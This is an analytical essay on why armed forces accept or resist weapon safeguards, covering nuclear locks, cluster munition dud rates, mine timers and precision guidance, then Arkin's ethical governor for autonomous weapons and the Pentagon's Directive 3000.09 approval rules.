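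Besides concerns about performance, politics may also have contributed to the resistance. A mailing-list post titled *When your security is too secure* attributes much of it to senior generals who thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and who took the order as a sign that he didn't trust them.

### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in U.S. silos. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on those until they had a feasibility report. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the missiles, later had a panel in each launch center that sent an eight-digit code to unlock them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that until 1977 this code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, did not know this. In a 2004 column, reposted in *CDI.ORG is now owned by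 a domain squatter* (2013), Blair recalled McNamara assuring him that he had personally seen to the locks on the Minuteman force.

The Air Force told Congress that a code of eight zeros had never been used to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own documents. The 1973 manual shows the code switches set to 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for changing them. The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes a plan to remove the enable code from the launch centers, so the code must have been there before. The evidence strongly favors Blair's main point that the code did nothing to stop a crew from launching.

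Bellovin instead disputes that the panel was a permissive action link, because those are inside the bomb and this panel controlled the missile. The 1962 locks were also meant to defeat people who captured a weapon abroad, so SAC wasn't defying Kennedy's order. But SAC had made a safeguard ineffective, and the defense secretary who thought that safeguard essential believed it worked.

Strategic Air Command (SAC) adopted a real launch code in 1977, largely to save money on staff. It wanted fewer launch officers working more shifts, so it decided to let one of the two on duty nap. That weakened the rule that two people must always watch each other, so SAC needed another barrier to unauthorized launch. Under the new system, the crew received the code from outside, as part of the launch order. The Navy's missile submarines, which are hard to reach by radio, had no equivalent until 1997.

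### The 1 percent rule for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters bomblets, from a few dozen to several hundred, over a wide area. Some fail to explode and can kill farmers and children years later. In May 2008 more than 100 governments agreed to ban these weapons. The United States did not join them, and on June 19 Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a milder policy. Through 2018, American forces needed a regional commander's approval to use cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. After that, the policy banned their use, with no waivers. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Policy on cluster bombs decried* thought ten years was far too long to wait.

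The ban never took effect. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy on November 30, 2017. The new policy let commanders keep using the old cluster munitions in extreme situations until the services had enough better ones, and it set no new deadline. New purchases still had to meet the 1 percent standard or have "advanced features" that reduced the danger from duds. The War Zone's *Here's What You Need to Know About the US Military's New Cluster* describes one such feature, a mechanism that disarms or destroys a bomblet within 15 minutes.

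A Pentagon spokesman said that giving up existing stocks of cluster munitions would have created "a critical capability gap" (Doubleday, *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*, 2017). The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024) sets out the military case. One shell can hit many targets across an area, including targets whose exact position the gunners don't know, and in some Army and Marine units cluster munitions supplied up to half of the supporting artillery and rocket fire. Officials argued that an army without them would need more guns and aircraft, and would fire heavier barrages of ordinary shells that could destroy more of the surrounding buildings. Shanahan and the admiral commanding US forces in the Pacific both had a war with North Korea in mind.

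Some replacements existed. The Army was spending $1.3 billion on a rocket warhead without bomblets, according to Human Rights Watch (2017), and the Air Force had a cluster bomb that it said met the standard. But the Army's artillery held about 80 percent of American cluster munitions, and the Army only began testing a possible replacement for its 155 mm guns, an Israeli shell, in 2017. The gap was much smaller for rockets than for guns, yet Shanahan lifted the deadline for both. Officials told Human Rights Watch afterward that the date had only ever been "an aspirational goal". The Pentagon was partly responsible for the gap, since it had known about the deadline for nine years and Shanahan conceded that years of budgets had "under-invested in replacement systems".

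Human Rights Watch also pointed out that the United States had used cluster munitions just once since 2003, in Yemen in 2009. Their rare use is limited evidence that the military didn't need them, because American forces spent those years fighting insurgents, who rarely mass in the open, and the Pentagon wanted the weapons for a war against a large army. When the United States sent cluster shells to Ukraine in 2023, officials said that they worked better than ordinary shells against some targets and put less wear on the guns. Ukraine was also running out of ordinary shells, so the decision doesn't show which kind it would have chosen with plenty of both.

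Even the dud rate was disputed. Manufacturers claimed that 2 to 5 percent of bomblets failed to explode, while mine clearers often reported 10 to 30 percent, because bomblets used in combat land in mud, catch in trees and age in storage. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports the worst gap. The maker of Israel's M85 bomblet advertised a hazardous dud rate below 0.1 percent, but researchers who examined M85 strike sites in Lebanon found that about 10 percent had failed.

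The percentage is also a poor guide to the danger because it doesn't reflect how many bomblets each shell carries. A common American cluster shell carries 72 bomblets. Defense Daily's *Cluster Munitions Under Consideration For Ukraine Have Dud Rate Below 2.35%* gives the Pentagon's upper figure for the shells it considered sending, and at 2.35 percent, 1,000 shells would leave about 1,700 duds. At 14 percent, the low end of the test results that Human Rights Watch cites for older bomblets, they would leave about 10,000. The Israeli shell, which the Army calls the XM1208, carries only nine bomblets, so 1,000 shells would leave 90 duds at the promised 1 percent. If the fuzes did as badly as the M85's and the true rate were 10 percent, they would leave 900, about half as many as the Pentagon's figure implies for the older shell.

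The Army eventually bought the shell. Jacobs and Houlahan (2026), two members of Congress, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about a September 30, 2025, contract for $210 million of XM1208s, with a ceiling of $829.1 million. They asked what dud rate the Pentagon expected and how it had tested for duds. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Army also wants American factories to be able to make at least 30,000 shells a year. So the 1 percent standard survived as a rule for new purchases, where it did not require the Army to give up weapons it already had. Opponents of the deal argue that any cluster munition is too dangerous to civilians.

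### Mines with a timer

Land mines, a crude form of autonomous weapon, can stay dangerous for decades. In the 1970s, the US military began to field mines that destroy themselves. A timer blows the mine up after a set period, typically four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. If the timer fails, the battery that powers the fuze runs down within a few months, which should leave the mine inert.

Mines that stop working after a set time suited an army that expected to advance. Ordinary mines block the side that laid them as well as the enemy, and American commanders in the 1991 Gulf War were reluctant to use mines partly because they would slow their own troops. A timer lets a commander close a road for two days and then send troops down it. The timer also protected civilians, and in 2004 President George W. Bush's administration decided to stop using mines without one after 2010.

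The self-destruct timers did not work as well as promised. American forces laid about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War. At the failure rate the Pentagon claimed, about a dozen should have failed to explode, but the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that a clearance contractor had found nearly 2,000 unexploded mines of this kind in one sector of Kuwait. Many of these probably had dead batteries, but a deminer can't tell that by looking.

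American policy on using even these mines has since changed repeatedly. In 2014 President Barack Obama gave up antipersonnel mines everywhere except the Korean peninsula. The Trump administration lifted the limit in January 2020, when a Pentagon official put the chance of a mine remaining active past its set life at six in a million. President Joe Biden restored the limit in June 2022, then approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine in November 2024. Hegseth rescinded Biden's policy in December 2025. The military, which had long accepted the timer, was resisting a ban on all antipersonnel mines.

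The 1997 mine-ban treaty forbids all antipersonnel mines that a victim sets off, with or without a timer. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. The five countries' defense ministers cited the threat from Russia and said their countries needed every available means of defending their borders. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012, so it also had to consider the price of replacing them.

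All five states still belong to an older agreement, the amended mines protocol of 1996. It requires an army that lays antipersonnel mines by hand either to fence, mark and guard the minefield or to use mines that destroy and deactivate themselves. No more than one in ten of these mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Self-destruct timers help an attacking army keep moving, but a country that wants a barrier along its border for years has to replace such mines every few weeks. Fencing and guarding longer-lasting mines would probably be cheaper.

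Other weapons may meet some of the demand for mines. In *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*, Chambers (2026) reports that the US Army first fielded the XM204 in Europe on December 4, 2025. The munition attacks vehicles from above, so it can do part of a minefield's job, but it won't stop infantry walking through a forest.

### Precision guidance

Air forces bought guided bombs voluntarily. Between 1965 and 1968, American aircraft flew 871 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam and lost 11 planes without bringing it down. On May 13, 1972, 14 aircraft with laser-guided bombs knocked out a span.

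The arithmetic explains why accuracy is so valuable. Engineers describe a bomb's accuracy by its circular error probable, *C*, the radius around the aim point within which half the bombs land. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance *r* of the aim point is

1 − 2^(−(*r*/*C*)²)

The number of bombs needed for a 90 percent chance of at least one such hit is then about 3.3 × (*C*/*r*)². If a bomb must land within 10 meters of the target and *C* is 100 meters, the force needs about 330 bombs, and nearly all of them fall on something else. If *C* is 10 meters, it needs four. Cutting the error to a tenth therefore cuts the number of bombs to about a hundredth, which uses less fuel and endangers fewer aircrews and people living nearby.

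Price and weather still limited the use of guided bombs. Guided weapons made up less than a tenth of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because cloud and smoke block laser guidance. The Air Force and Navy then developed a satellite-guided tail kit that could steer ordinary bombs in any weather. The kit cost about $20,000, compared with roughly $1 million for a cruise missile. By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, guided weapons made up about two thirds of the total.

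Precision reduces the harm from each strike, other things being equal, but total harm may not fall, because commanders can use accurate bombs on buildings in crowded cities that nobody would have dared to attack with less accurate ones. Accuracy also doesn't help when the target's location is wrong, as the 50 failed strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 showed. The military advantage isn't permanent either. In Ukraine, Russian jamming reduced the hit rate of a satellite-guided American shell to under 10 percent, and Ukrainian gunners largely stopped using it.

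### Comparing the four

| | Nuclear locks | 1 percent rule | Timers on mines | Precision guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the cost | A minute or two, plus a small chance of a useless weapon in a nuclear war | Loss of most existing cluster shells | A barrier that lasts days instead of years | A higher price per bomb, but far fewer bombs |
| Who bore it | Nuclear units in Europe | Artillery units | Mostly defenders of a fixed border | The force that also gained from it |
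| Could anyone measure it? | The delay, yes; wartime failures, no | Dud rates, roughly; the capability gap, not in public | Mostly | Yes, on a test range |
| Was there a substitute? | Releasing codes to the field | For rockets, partly; for guns, not yet | Fences and guards; weapons against vehicles | Unguided bombs, which were worse |
| Who could impose it? | The president | The defense secretary, until a successor disagreed | Presidents and treaties, both reversible | Nobody needed to |

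The size of the expected performance loss predicts surprisingly little about whether armed forces accept a safeguard. The military feared that nuclear locks could, at worst, leave an army unable to fire back in a nuclear war, but it tolerated them anyway. Whether the force that bears the loss also gets the benefit seems to matter more. SAC wanted a real launch code once it could get the savings, and air forces paid for guidance because they benefited from it. By contrast, under the 1 percent rule, artillery units would have given up shells for the sake of villagers in a future war zone.

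Authority also helped, but its effect depended on how the decision was carried out. Kennedy's decision put hardware inside thousands of bombs, and later officials would have had to pay to remove it. Gates issued a memo with a deadline ten years away, which another memo was enough to undo. Even a firm presidential order could not have produced a replacement shell by 2019, though an earlier deadline for starting work on one might have.

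Limits on cluster shells were the most fiercely disputed safeguard, and their effect on performance was the least well measured. The Pentagon published no comparison of how an artillery unit would fight with and without the shells, so Congress had to take its word that losing them would leave a capability gap. Critics had no such comparison either.

Four cases are too few to show which of the five explanations are right, especially when several predict the same outcome in each case. These four are also well known, partly because people fought over them or because they were very successful. If engineers dropped a safeguard from a first draft because a general objected, few records of it would remain. Nearly all the evidence is American, and the verdicts depend on the date. An observer in 1970 would have counted the Minuteman code as a failure, and one in 2010 might have counted the 1 percent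 rule as a success. All four safeguards also involve physical equipment, while an update can remove a software check overnight.

Comparing armies that faced the same rule at the same time would be more informative. Norway and Finland both border Russia and both belonged to the mine-ban treaty in 2025, but only Finland left. Finland's border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometers long and Norway's is about 200, so Finland would be expected to be more likely to leave if military disadvantage mattered. But Norway had also helped create the treaty, which may explain why it stayed.

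## What became of the ethical governor?

The ethical governor does little for an armed force except keep its robots within the rules, whereas a coded lock also protects a weapon from thieves and a guidance kit reduces the number of bombs needed. What happened to the governor might therefore show whether armed forces reject a safeguard because it reduces performance.

In 2006 the US Army Research Office gave Ronald Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech a contract to survey opinion on lethal robots and to build software that would hold such a robot to the laws of war. Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists a small staff of three half-time graduate students, one undergraduate and Arkin himself at a tenth of his time. He reported that the team had met every goal in three years. There is no public sign that any armed force has since put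 the ethical governor on a weapon.

### How the governor decides

Arkin's ethical governor is named after the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between a robot's controller, which proposes actions, and the hardware that carries them out.

The governor applies a list of rules that each forbid or require an attack. Each rule is a record containing its source, a plain English description, whether it is in force, and a logical condition that the software can test. Rules from the law of war stay in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them takes two-key permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

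1. The governor gathers evidence. It takes in sensor readings, the proposed attack, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence, and turns them into simple statements, such as that the target is inside the kill zone or near a medical facility. It rebuilds these statements each time the controller proposes an action.
2. It tests the prohibitions. If the condition of even one prohibition is true, the attack stops here.
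3. It looks for an obligation. At least one rule must require force in this situation, such as an order to attack enemy convoys. If none does, the robot holds its fire, even though nothing forbids the attack.
4. It searches for a proportionate way to attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries every release position that would neutralize the target, discards those that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that harm is still too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less effective weapon, and so on until it runs out.
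5. It lets the attack through or suppresses it. After a suppression the robot resumes its mission, and the governor reports the rule concerned to the planning software and the operator, so that either can look for another way to do the job.

The prototype represents a target's importance as a number from 1 to 5, which the team called military necessity. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage. The values were hypothetical, but somebody would have to choose the number for a real target. At level 5 the limit on collateral damage no longer restricts a strike, though the ban on hitting a hospital still applies. A commander who found the governor a nuisance could therefore remove much of its performance penalty by rating every target a 5.

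In other places the governor is stricter than the law. The law of war lets a soldier attack a military objective without an order that specifically requires it, but the governor allows an attack only with such an order. If a staff officer forgot to list fuel trucks, the robot would not attack them. The rule on cultural property is also broader in its logical form. Its plain-English description forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical condition blocks an attack on any identified target *near* a cultural landmark. A programmer has to decide how near, and that distance helps determine how many lawful targets the robot can't attack.

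### Two simulated missions

The team tested the prototype in a simulator, on a fixed-wing drone carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 laser-guided bombs. The drone flew a set route looking for enemy soldiers and vehicles and could attack only inside two kill zones. Its targets had a military necessity of 2. For the demonstration, the controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, so all the restraint came from the governor.

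In one mission, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered for a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a kill zone and the software has identified them correctly, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. The governor blocks the attack and reports why.

This scene re-enacts a real event. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, trace it to an Associated Press story of September 2006 about American forces who declined to bomb a Taliban funeral. NBC News had reported that Army officers wanted to attack about 190 men in the cemetery but that the rules of engagement prevented it. The officers lost a target because of a constraint that people were already enforcing, so a governor that also forbade the attack would have lost them nothing more.

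In the other mission, an enemy convoy stops in the second kill zone, with a hospital nearby to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition covers the convoy, and a rule requires attacks on enemy convoys, so the governor searches for a point at which to release the bomb. It rejects any point from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that outright. It also rejects points from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify that. It then finds a point that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi. The governor permits this because no release point avoids all civilian harm and level 2 allows a little of it.

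A commander would have little to complain about in the convoy mission, since the drone attacks its target with its best weapon.

### The penalty in the weapon table

The good result for the convoy depends on figures that the team made up. These are the assumed effects of three weapons against a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| | Chance of success | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to civilians | Radius of damage to buildings |
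|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

With these numbers, the bomb can land up to 1,000 feet from the convoy and still reach it, but it damages buildings only within 500 feet. Even if the convoy had parked against the hospital wall, the drone could have dropped the bomb 500 to 1,000 feet away on the side away from the hospital. Several buildings around the convoy would make this harder, but the drone has a lot of room to shift its aim. A real 500-pound bomb that landed 1,000 feet from a convoy would probably leave most of the trucks running, so a real governor would have fewer release points and would reject the bomb more often.

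Suppose that the governor had rejected the bomb and fallen back on the Hellfire. The chance of destroying the convoy would have dropped from 90 percent to 20 percent. If the drone fired all four missiles, and each had an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.59

or about 59 percent. Getting back to 90 percent would take 11 missiles. The assumption of independence is also generous, because the trucks will scatter after the first explosion, and smoke that spoils one shot may spoil the next. And the drone would have no missiles left for the rest of its flight.

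The effect on a whole campaign depends on how often the governor forces the switch. If it does so in a share *f* of attacks on convoys, and the drone fires all four missiles each time, the average chance of success is about 0.90 − 0.31*f*. If the governor forces the switch in one attack in ten, the average falls from 90 to 87 percent, which a commander might not notice. The average is just under 75 percent if the switch happens in half of attacks, as it could in a city.

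A human crew that obeyed the law would incur most of this performance penalty too, because it couldn't bomb the hospital either. The governor itself accounts only for any further losses from overly wide safety margins, orders that nobody entered, misread sensors or slow calculation.

Arkin's team measured none of these. It did not report how long the governor took to decide, although searching through every weapon and release position must take some time, and it did not count lost targets. An experiment would have been fairly easy to run, because the controller already proposed an attack on every enemy it found. The team could have sent the same simulated drone against a few hundred randomly placed convoys, once with the governor on and once with it off. But it was trying to show that the idea could work, and two worked examples were enough for that.

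A simulation of this kind would still have missed what is probably the largest loss in performance. The governor relies on other software to tell soldiers from civilians and attach a degree of certainty to each identification. The robot may attack only if this certainty exceeds a threshold set before the mission. A higher threshold spares more civilians but lets more enemy soldiers and trucks escape, and how many escape for each civilian spared depends entirely on how good the recognition software is. Since the simulated drone identified its targets correctly, the demonstration could not measure this tradeoff.

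### The responsibility advisor and the override

Arkin's team also built the responsibility advisor, a program that makes people accept responsibility before a mission. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The program shows the obligations to use force one at a time, along with news stories about similar cases, and the operator must tick a box to accept each obligation. It does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's last training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility.

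All of this happens before takeoff, so it takes minutes of preparation instead of seconds in combat. Whether it does any good is uncertain, partly because people who click through the same boxes every morning may well stop reading them. In the feasibility test, one of the experimenters played an untrained user and checked that the right warnings appeared. The test covered the cemetery mission and another that recreated video of an American helicopter crew killing a wounded man on instruction. Arkin and colleagues were running further experiments on whether the advice made people follow the law more closely.

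The design also lets people override the governor in either direction. A single operator can stop the robot from firing, instantly and without giving a reason. To make it fire when the governor has blocked an attack, two people must each send a coded authorization, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator must first read an explanation of every rule the attack would break and check off each one. The system then reports the override to higher authorities, and the design also calls for notifying military lawyers and "International Authorities."

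An override should make a safeguard easier to accept for an army that worries about losing targets, because it limits the worst case, but this one would help only a little. The two authorizations have to come from outside the weapon's launching platform, so they need a working radio link, and one of the main military reasons for autonomy is to let a robot fight when the enemy is jamming the radio. Jerome Wiesner's answer to a similar problem with nuclear locks was to release the codes in an emergency. Arkin and colleagues instead thought it might be wise to leave out the override, so that the system could "only err on the side of not firing". It is also hard to imagine the Pentagon agreeing to automatically notify anyone abroad of its own possible war crimes.

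### Better than a soldier, or better than an unrestrained robot?

Arkin knew that performance mattered to his sponsors. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* described the goal as an ethical benefit, "ideally without eroding mission performance when compared to human warfighters". He had reasons to think this possible. A robot does not need to defend itself, so it can wait for a better look at a doubtful target when a frightened soldier might shoot. It does not get angry, and it could combine data from many sensors faster than a person can. The standard of human conduct it had to improve on was also low. In a 2006 survey by the US Army's surgeon general, about 10 percent of soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved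 dignity and respect.

But a buyer who has decided to buy a robot will probably compare it with the same robot without the governor. A governed robot could outperform soldiers at both fighting and obeying the law, and still destroy fewer targets than an ungoverned one. Arkin's comparison with soldiers is therefore a good argument for replacing some of them with governed robots, but a much weaker argument for including the governor when an officer could have the robot without it.

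Arkin saw little demand for the ethical benefit. At a defense industry meeting in August 2014, he showed a slide of the military's motives for using robots: needing fewer soldiers, fighting over larger areas, letting each soldier strike farther, and losing fewer of its own troops. He added that reducing ethical infractions "does not yet appear anywhere", though this was "hopefully changing" (Arkin, 2014, *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*). He gave the same four motives three years later in a chapter for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017). This is one researcher's reading, and he had an interest in the answer, but he had worked on Pentagon projects for decades and was well placed to know.

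### Critics who wanted no governor at all

The loudest objections came from academics who opposed autonomous weapons, and these had little to do with performance. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Noel Sharkey (2012), a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, criticized the governor's lack of perception. He called it a "back-end system" that relies on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. It cannot itself tell a wounded soldier from a baby. Sharkey slightly overstated the case in writing that it had no inference engine, since the prototype used a logic interpreter to test its rules, but a logic interpreter cannot correct false information from a camera.

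Sharkey also separated an easy proportionality problem from a hard one. The easy problem is choosing the weapon and aim point that do the least harm, and the US military already had software for that. If a bomb near a school would kill 200 children, the right munition might reduce the number to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all when 50 children will die. The governor addresses the easy problem by searching through weapons and release points, but for the hard one it relies on a number in its table of military necessity that someone else supplies.

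Sharkey also objected to the vocabulary. Arkin's team had added a variable called guilt, which rises whenever the system registers a violation and disables the robot's weapons once it passes a limit. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat, and worried that words like "guilt" and "compassion" would lead generals and politicians to expect moral judgment from a machine that had none. The variable could also seriously reduce the robot's performance, since it would disarm the robot in the middle of a battle, and might do so after only a few false alarms.

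The philosopher Robert Sparrow agreed that perception was the immediate obstacle. A robot hunting armed men must distinguish a rifle from a folded umbrella. Even perfect object recognition would not be enough to identify legitimate targets, because a decommissioned tank may be standing in a playground for children to climb on. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) also argued that the governor treats ethics as a set of clear rules with clear priorities, whereas applying the law requires a wide understanding of politics, strategy and human behavior. Asking a human whenever the software is unsure would give up the speed and independence from radio links that make autonomy attractive. It might also fail, because software that is unreliable at judging hard cases can't be trusted to recognize them.

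Sparrow conceded that robots might identify targets reliably in some settings, such as submarine warfare, air combat, and tank battles in a defined area. This helps explain the lack of buyers. A governor is most reliable in those settings, but they contain few civilians, so it would seldom stop anything there.

Sparrow's deepest objection does not depend on how well the software works. Following the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he holds that a person who kills in war must still relate to the enemy as a human being, and that this relation is missing when a machine chooses whom to kill. He admits that the argument is stronger if the robot itself is seen as the killer than if it is only a tool of the officer who sent it. On either view, the weapon would still be unacceptable even if the governor never made a mistake and did not reduce performance.

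William Fleischman, a computer scientist at Villanova University, thought the research itself was immoral. In a conference paper, *Why We Should Not Build Autonomous Robotic Weapons*, he suggested that the work might serve as a "salve to the consciences" of researchers who took military money, and argued that no software project could meet its goal in the confusion of combat. In a later paper, *Just say “no!” to lethal autonomous robotic weapons* (2015), he called the governor an "ethical smoke-screen" that legitimized the weapons, and urged engineers to refuse to work on them.

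In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, after its crew mistook the plane for an attacking fighter. Arkin blamed the crew's tendency under stress to fit new information to their expectations, a tendency a robot need not share. Fleischman blamed the software at least as much, because it had reused a tracking label and so confused the climbing airliner with a fighter coming in to land. If Fleischman is right, an ethical governor on the *Vincennes* might have received the same bad data and approved the shot.

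The smokescreen charge depends on the governor having been useful to the Pentagon, at least for public relations. Armed forces had critics to answer by 2012, when Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons. A government that wanted political cover could have adopted the governor, or at least advertised it, at little expense. There is no sign that the Pentagon did either, which counts somewhat against Fleischman's view of the research's purpose.

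### Did the military reject it?

The military had heard about the governor. Arkin's final report lists talks in 2007 at an autonomy workshop run by the defense secretary's office and at a Navy weapons center, and talks in 2009 to an Army Science Board study of armed ground robots and at an Air Force symposium on drones. The report does not record how the audiences reacted.

The closest thing to an official response came in July 2012 from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. According to Sharkey, the board discussed Arkin's work and concluded that treating unmanned systems as able to reason about morality "distracts from designing appropriate rules of engagement". It wanted to focus on what it called operational morality, the professional ethics of the people who design, deploy and handle robots. A HuffPost commentary that year inferred that the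 Pentagon did not seem to endorse ethical governors.

The board's objection was about distraction, and the passage that Sharkey and HuffPost quote does not mention delay, lost targets or price. In the same passage, the board complained that many companies and program managers seemed to treat autonomy as exempt from operational responsibilities, which suggests that it did not want fewer rules. Elsewhere, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* lists robot ethics among the issues relevant to the department. The criticism also applies more to the governor's name than to what its code does. A program that checks whether a target is near a hospital does not reason about morality, and someone who wanted clear rules of engagement might find it useful. The board only gives advice, so its opinion was not a decision to reject anything.

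I found no public record of a program office that tested the governor and complained of the delay, or of an officer who listed the targets it would have lost. This is only weak evidence that performance costs weren't what kept the governor from being adopted, because armies seldom publish their reasons for not buying a laboratory prototype. Some officers surely disliked the idea. According to a 1976 article on Vietnam that Arkin cites, combat commanders saw the laws of war as "unnecessary" and "unrealistic" restraints that made victory less likely. Officers with that view would not have welcomed software that enforced those laws.

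But the governor would probably have stayed in the laboratory even without any loss of performance, because there were other obstacles. The perception software it needed did not exist. Arkin's 2014 list of open research questions still included telling combatants from noncombatants in battlefield conditions, recognizing surrender, and finding any agreed way to test an ethical machine. There was also almost no use for the governor, since people controlled the armed drones of the time and decided when to fire, and the military's collateral damage estimates already covered much of what it checks. Arkin and colleagues did propose a version for remotely piloted weapons, in which the software would warn the operator of a violation and require a second pull of the trigger. This version would have worked with existing drones, at least for rules that depend only on a map, but there is no record of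 the military adopting it.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, issued in November 2012, did not call for an ethical governor, though Pentagon officials had every opportunity to know of Arkin's work. A program manager who added one would have spent money on a feature that no rule required and no commander had requested.

Some military researchers took up the idea where perception was less of a problem. A group at the Naval Postgraduate School designed similar checks for unmanned submarines, to keep a vehicle out of forbidden areas while it completes a search. To follow that rule, a submarine needs only its own position and does not have to identify anyone. This fits the view that perception was the main barrier, although the work was still research and any navigator would accept the rule.

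Arkin adapted his own version for health care. By 2014 the National Science Foundation was supporting work on applying his ethical architecture to Parkinson's disease. In the 2017 UNODA chapter, he described a governor for a small humanoid robot that steps in when relations between a patient and a caregiver go wrong. Its rules came from occupational therapy manuals. He still called the military governor a prototype and thought ethical software of this kind was probably "a decade or two away" from the battlefield.

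## What do procurement rules require, and what has been dropped as too slow?

No company had to build an ethical governor, because no contract called for one. Pentagon policy binds the Pentagon's own offices, and contractors have to deliver only what their contracts specify. A constraint therefore becomes part of a weapon only after officials have turned it into a contract requirement that a company can build and a tester can check.

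### From a policy to a product

The rule that an operator must be able to switch a weapon off can serve as an example, with invented figures:

1. Senior officials set a policy that operators must have a clear way to deactivate an autonomous weapon.
2. The office that runs the program turns the policy into a requirement. It might demand that an abort command stop a drone within two seconds in at least 99 percent of attempts, even when the enemy is jamming the radio.
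3. Contracting officers write the requirement into the contract, and the company prices the work.
4. Testers try the abort command under realistic conditions.
5. Officials compare the results with the requirement, then approve the weapon, reject it or send it back.
6. If the need is urgent, a more senior official may waive some of these steps.

The reliability figure in the second step largely determines the delay in the fourth. Even if the abort command never fails, testers need 299 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that it works at least 99 percent of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At 20 trials a day, that takes 15 days. If the requirement is 99.9 percent, they need 2,995 successes, which takes about five months. They may have to repeat much of this testing whenever the company retrains the software, though simulation can replace some of the flights.

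Some projects fall short at the second step. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials on four of them said their project's requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage.

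The officials told the GAO that better access to expertise would help. The division that teaches the tenets had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The tenets come from a 2021 memo, which carries less force than a formal instruction, and a busy program office can easily leave them out. None of this suggests that the officials had weighed the tenets and found them too burdensome.

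### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not mines, cyber weapons or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, along with the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding.

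Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire at objects and not at people
- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles in the same way, an exemption added in 2023
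- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers

A ship's close-in gun is therefore exempt, but a drone that hunts trucks on its own is not.

Before development, the three officials must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also verify that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they must see test results from realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behavior, and that lawyers have completed their review.

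The drafters clearly considered performance. In the glossary, they explain that minimizing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". They also require fresh approval for a new version only if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings differ so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. A program office with a sensibly broad initial approval could therefore retrain its software many times without going back to the three officials, although it would still have to test the changes.

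When military need is urgent, any of the officials involved may ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate rules on testing and legal review, so a weapon that skips the senior review should still go through both.

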